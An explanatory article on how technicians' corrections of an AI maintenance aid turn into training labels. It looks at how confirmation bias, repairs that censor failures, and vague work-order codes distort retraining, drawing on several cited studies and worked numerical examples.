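A technician who rejects a wrong diagnosis and finds the real fault has learned something that could improve the aid. Developers want to feed such corrections back into the model so that it makes fewer mistakes the longer a plant uses it. But the model learns from what people recorded about a fault, which may differ from what was wrong with the machine.

### From suggestion to training label

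Suppose the aid reports outer-ring bearing damage on the cooling-water pump, but a loose mounting bolt is causing the vibration. The model can learn from its mistake only if this information is preserved through six steps.

| Step | Who does it | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The aid | Its confidence and the other faults it considered, if the software stores only the top diagnosis |
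| Inspection | Technician | Which checks the technician made, or whether they made any |
| Repair | Technician or contractor | The pump's original condition |
| Closing code | Technician or planner | The cause, if they choose a general code |
| Label | Data engineer, often with a script | The difference between "no fault" and "not worth repairing yet" |
| Retraining | Vendor or the plant's data team | Rare faults, if common ones swamp them |

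The closing code is the category someone selects when they close the work order. The label is the answer the model should learn to give for that case.

A repair can remove the evidence that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. If the aid diagnoses a faulty bearing in a vibrating pump but the real cause is loose bolts, a technician who replaces the bearing will probably also tighten the bolts while reassembling the pump. The vibration stops, the technician records "bearing replaced" on the work order, and the aid appears to have been right. Only someone who examined the old bearing would know that it was healthy.

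### Confirming a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a plant has 1,000 faults a year and the model misdiagnoses 10% of them. Technicians correct half of these 100 errors and confirm the other 950 diagnoses. The recorded agreement rate is then 95%, although the model was right only 90% of the time. The 50 uncorrected errors enter the training data as confirmed diagnoses.

If e is the model's error rate and c the share of its errors that technicians correct, then

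recorded agreement = 1 − e × c

If technicians get busier and correct only one error in five, recorded agreement rises to 98%. A manager who uses this figure to monitor the model will see an apparent improvement that comes only from people checking less.

Wrong labels on 5% of cases might do little harm if they were scattered at random, but a model's errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose the plant had 200 loose mountings, and all 100 of the model's errors were loose mountings misclassified as bearing damage. After the technicians' corrections, half of those 100, or a quarter of all loose mountings in the training data, would still be labelled "bearing damage".

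If a model learns the most common label for cases that look alike, retraining fixes the mistake when technicians correct more than half of these errors and reinforces it when they correct fewer. Technicians have to correct a larger share if real bearing damage sometimes produces the same readings. For example, if one in five of the confusing cases really is bearing damage, only 80% are errors, and technicians have to correct more than 62.5% of those for corrected labels to be the majority (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Developers can give corrections extra weight in training, but this also gives extra weight to mistaken corrections.

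Retraining can also improve a model overall while making a particular bias worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) concluded this from theory and from experiments with images and language, not maintenance data. It found that the loop, in which a model's outputs become later training data, is more stable when those outputs are consistently calibrated, meaning that they match the frequencies in the data. For example, if 60% of a plant's ambiguous cases are bearing damage, a model that reports bearing damage in all of them will push the records towards 100%.

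### When corrections take effort

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct fewer errors when a correction means extra work. Its 2,784 participants were online workers, not industrial staff. Each saw ten tables from company reports, and every table came with a suggested value for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a given year. Participants believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had written them.

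Everyone had to say whether each value was right. A randomly chosen half also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

The extra work of having to enter the correct value made people more reluctant to reject suggestions. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer right suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

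That trade-off could still be bad for retraining. In a plant where 90% of suggestions are right, rejecting fewer of the right ones could make the records more accurate overall. But more of the model's errors would stay in the records uncorrected, and those are the cases that matter most for retraining.

Some errors were also much easier to catch than others. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. If technicians are similar, they will correct an obviously implausible diagnosis but often confirm one that confuses two faults with similar symptoms. Most of the errors left in the training data would then be the ones that are hard to catch.

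Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. People who had been more sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors. Every group received suggestions, so the experiment can't show how accurate people would have been on their own.

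The researchers recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another enter the corrections. In a plant, the technician could mark a diagnosis as wrong with one tap, and a reliability engineer could work out the right code later. The plant could also make confirming a diagnosis take as much work as rejecting it. The experiment tested neither arrangement.

Software can also leave a field blank when it is unsure. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to converting troubleshooting flowcharts from a consumer-electronics factory into searchable data, because people notice a gap more easily than a plausible error. The software draws an arrow between two boxes only when it has found an arrowhead. In the test, 85.5% of the arrows it drew were right, but it found only 54.6% of all the arrows. By the same reasoning, an aid that fills in closing codes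 should leave out the doubtful ones.

### Failures that a repair prevents

When an aid warns that a bearing will fail within a month and a technician replaces it, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), a research review, describes this as maintenance "censoring" future failures. An observation is censored when it ends before the event being studied happens.

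Suppose the aid flags 100 machines, and 60 of them would fail within the month without repair. Technicians repair 80 of the 100, chosen at random, and every repair works. Of the 20 they leave alone, 12 fail. The data team can count these results in three ways.

| What counts as a correct alert | Share of alerts that appear correct |
|---|---|
| A failure within the month | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| A failure or a repair | 92 of 100 (92%) |
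| A failure, counting only machines without a repair | 12 of 20 (60%) |

If the team counts only failures as correct alerts, the model will be retrained on data that labels most of its good warnings as false alarms. If the team also counts repairs, every needless repair will be labelled a correct alert. Leaving out the repaired machines gives the true figure of 60%, but only because the technicians chose which machines to repair at random. Real technicians would probably repair the machines that looked worst, so the remaining machines would make the aid seem less accurate than it is.

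Medical researchers have studied the same problem. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians acting on warnings from a published model that predicts harm to patients. The model's measured AUC fell significantly as the clinicians intervened more often and more effectively, although its predictions were as good as before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a theoretical study, finds that a drop in this kind of measure after a model is introduced may indicate a benefit. A plant that discards an aid because its measured accuracy fell after installation could therefore be discarding one that works.

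Missing outcomes can also make a model look better than it is. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated systems that learn the outcome only for cases the model selects. In one simulation, the AUC was 0.799 among the selected cases but 0.679 in an unbiased sample. Retraining didn't solve the problem, because the model never selected some groups and so never received labels for them. A plant that inspects only machines with alerts risks the same result, because a fault type that never triggers an alert may not enter the training data until something breaks.

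Replacing parts before they fail also distorts estimates of how long they last. Suppose four of ten bearings fail after 6 months and the other six would last 24, but the plant replaces those six after 12. The average life would have been 16.8 months without the early replacements, but the only recorded failures are at 6 months. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) warns that a planner who uses only completed lifetimes may replace machines too often. The paper instead uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that would count the six replaced bearings as having lasted at least 12 months. This removes much of the distortion, but no method can determine from these records what would have happened after month 12.

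In *Cycling into the workshop* (2024), a study of Barcelona's shared bicycles, predictions were worst for chains. Chains had the fewest units in the data and a much larger share of censored units than other parts, and either could explain the errors.

Another distortion arises because failure-prone machines tend to get more maintenance. If a model doesn't account for this, maintenance could appear to cause failures. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) corrects for this statistically, but notes that randomly assigning different amounts of maintenance to similar machines would be ideal. A plant could do this on a small scale by randomly postponing some repairs that are safe to delay. It would have to accept a few extra breakdowns to learn how useful its alerts are.

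### Codes that hide the cause

Even if a technician finds the real cause, it may never be recorded in a usable form. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of work orders from a rice-processing plant. The orders listed costs and materials but mostly omitted the symptom, root cause and action taken. One elevator had three orders that month, for a bearing change, a sprocket change and "general maintenance", and nothing linked them as one recurring problem. A model trained on these orders would learn the bearing change as a successful repair even if it hadn't fixed the fault.

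More detailed codes don't necessarily help. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) defines 137 failure and maintenance codes to label work orders that had none. A technician searching such a list at the end of a shift might well choose the first code that seemed close enough.

Language models can use technicians' notes to recover some of the information missing from work orders. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) processed nine years of work orders from 280 turbines, 16,316 in total. One order was filed under "Hydraulic Systems" with an empty action field, although its notes described new brake pads. The language model assigned it to the drive-train brake and entered "Replace brake pads" as the action.

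It had less success where the original records were poorest. Of 1,251 orders with no code for the affected system, it assigned one with high confidence to only 40%. For 21% of all orders, it couldn't determine how the part had failed. It changed the type of maintenance in 24.5% of orders, but these changes didn't necessarily correct technicians' mistakes, because the original orders used only two types, corrective and predictive, and the researchers used six.

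Malyi checked a sample of 800 orders against the notes and approved 94.8% of the system codes but only 77.5% of the entries for how the part had failed. He was the only assessor and judged labels that the model had already proposed, so he may have anchored on them. He also approved system codes and maintenance types that the model had left unchanged, unless the notes clearly contradicted them. The true accuracy could therefore be lower than these approval rates.

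A language model can recover only what someone wrote. If the notes on the cooling-water pump say "replaced bearing, vibration gone", the model will reasonably label the case as bearing damage, and the loose bolt will remain unknown.

### Systems that learn from experts

Nikitin and Kaski (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, measured the benefit of expert feedback on data from real equipment, though only office computers. Their system predicts which computers will soon have problems and gives maintenance experts a ranked list. When an expert finds a wrong prediction, the system asks for the right answer and a rule, such as that a computer with many memory and software alerts needs immediate attention. The researchers translated these rules into code by hand.

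The system then combines the rules with the original model:

final score = α × model's score + (1 − α) × score from the rules

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model gets. Each rule gets more weight when a computer resembles the one that prompted the rule, so a rule about one unusual computer has little effect on the others.

The researchers tested this on three weeks of data from 1,075 computers at one company.

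| | Model alone | With 3 rules | With 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted problems that were real | 87% | 89% | 84% |
| Share of real problems predicted | 69% | 67% | 77% |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Adding three rules made no difference to the F1 score, while adding 20 raised it modestly. For every 100 computers with problems, the system with 20 rules found about eight more than the model alone, but it also gave about four more false alarms.

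The test counted an unusually high number of errors and warnings over the next five days as a "problem", whether or not anyone had confirmed a fault. The rules could also refer to earlier alerts, so they may have helped to predict later alerts without helping to find the cause. The researchers compared the rules only with no feedback, so the test doesn't show whether experts could have achieved the same by simply marking predictions as right or wrong.

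Nikitin and Kaski also checked live predictions with experts and customers on nine days. Most of the predictions they investigated led to a repair ticket, and many matched problems that users had noticed. They project from ticket counts that the system could eventually halve the number of tickets, but they did not measure a reduction.

The French electricity company EDF collects simpler feedback. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes its system for checking short-term production forecasts for thermal and hydroelectric plants. Each day the system lists the most abnormal forecasts, and experts accept or reject the alerts. EDF starts new sites with a general model and retrains it as these decisions accumulate. The general model lost about a third of its accuracy score when researchers applied it to unfamiliar data from thermal plants, but the study doesn't measure how much the experts'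 feedback improved it. Experts also review only the listed forecasts, so their decisions provide little information about anomalies that the system missed.

ITEA's EXPLAIN project likewise let operators and engineers trigger retraining through their feedback, but its published results include no measured gain from the corrections.

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) provides more detailed results, but with a simulated inspector. The detector stores small patches from photographs of faultless products and raises an alarm when part of a new photograph looks too different from all of them. If the inspector says a flagged product is fine, the system adds the unfamiliar patches from its photograph to the store. The correction takes effect immediately, without retraining.

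When the detector started with only ten photographs of faultless products, corrections significantly improved it in 12 of 15 product categories. They closed a median of 66% of the performance gap between it and a detector with a full set of photographs. Almost all the benefit came from correcting false alarms. In a separate test on toothbrushes, correcting only missed defects did not improve the detector.

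The method is vulnerable to inspectors' mistakes when it has few photographs, but the simulated inspector never made one. The initial store contained 78 patches, while a single photograph has 784. If an inspector approved a defective product, the system could add several hundred patches from it to the store and might then accept similar defects.

### What the remedies cost

The main remedies for bad labels address different problems, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

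| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about uncertain cases | Misses confident errors | Tests on benchmark data, factory images and warranty claims |
| Have people label a random sample without seeing the suggestion | Extra diagnosis time | A usual control condition in annotation research; no test of retraining in maintenance |
| Record the reason for an override | Under a minute per case, but may discourage corrections | Experts' rules improved predictions for office computers |
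| Confirm the cause after dismantling the machine | Labour, and sometimes downtime | No comparison with ordinary closing codes |

Asking only about uncertain cases is the usual form of active learning, in which the model selects the cases that people label. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) points out that labels in engineering are expensive, because getting one can mean sending an expert to the machine and stopping it. In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, checking the 20 least certain would find seven of the ten errors, but the other three would enter the training data as confirmed. The plant also couldn't estimate the model's accuracy from the 20 answers, because 35% of those diagnoses are wrong, compared with 10% overall.

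People may find the same cases difficult that the model does. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that a label is more likely to be wrong when the model is uncertain or the person is less accurate. Their method chooses which cases to label and who should label each one, to limit the worst expected error. They tested it on standard datasets and on warranty claims, which Ford's technicians sort into categories. In most settings, it matched or nearly matched the most accurate of the other methods, with only one label per case. To use it, a plant would need a reliable estimate of each technician's accuracy, and staff might object to being ranked.

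In the factory-image study, asking experts about uncertain cases was no better than asking about cases chosen at random. But Abbas and colleagues selected both sets of cases from images they already knew the detector had got wrong. The same shortcut affects their estimate, from the toothbrush test, that corrections take 43% as much effort as reviewing every image. A real inspector would also have to look at correct alarms to find the false ones, so the saving would be smaller.

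In blind labelling, a technician diagnoses a case without seeing the aid's suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used this as the control condition in an experiment on labelling quotations, with five people per quotation. A plant could use the randomly chosen unaided cases that help technicians maintain their skill as the same kind of control. It needs about 185 such cases for an 80% chance of detecting that a model with a recorded accuracy of 95% is right only 90% of the time. At 30 extra minutes per case and $60 an hour, this would cost about $5,600.

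However, blind labels still contain the technicians' own mistakes. If the model is right in 90% of cases and technicians alone in 80%, as in the earlier example, they could disagree in up to 28% of cases, and the plant would need a further test to settle about 50 of the 185. Looking for missed faults takes even more work. In the example with 1,000 pumps, two of the 933 without an alert were failing, so random inspections would find about one missed fault for every 467 pumps inspected.

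Technicians can record why they overrode a diagnosis simply by choosing between "wrong diagnosis", "right, but not worth repairing yet" and "couldn't check". The data team can then keep decisions about cost out of the labels. But if technicians have to give a reason only when they disagree with the aid, they may disagree less often, as in the emissions experiment. Asking them how they checked a diagnosis when they confirm it would make the effort more equal and show which diagnoses they confirmed without checking. Asking for feedback can also affect trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people who gave corrections could come to trust a system less and think it less accurate, even if it improved.

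Examining a removed part gives the strongest evidence about the cause. When a technician has already taken a bearing out, cutting it open and photographing the rings might take 15 minutes. Opening a pump only to obtain a label would rarely be worth the money. The person who examines the bearing should not know what the aid suggested. The finding has to go into the original work order, which the plant may have closed days earlier. These labels come only from machines that someone decided to open, so they reveal little about faults that the aid missed.

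The plant should keep some of its confirmed cases out of training and use them only to test the model. In the factory-image study, an early version of the correction method made the detector worse at inspecting new products in several categories, even though its accuracy rose on the images the inspector had reviewed.
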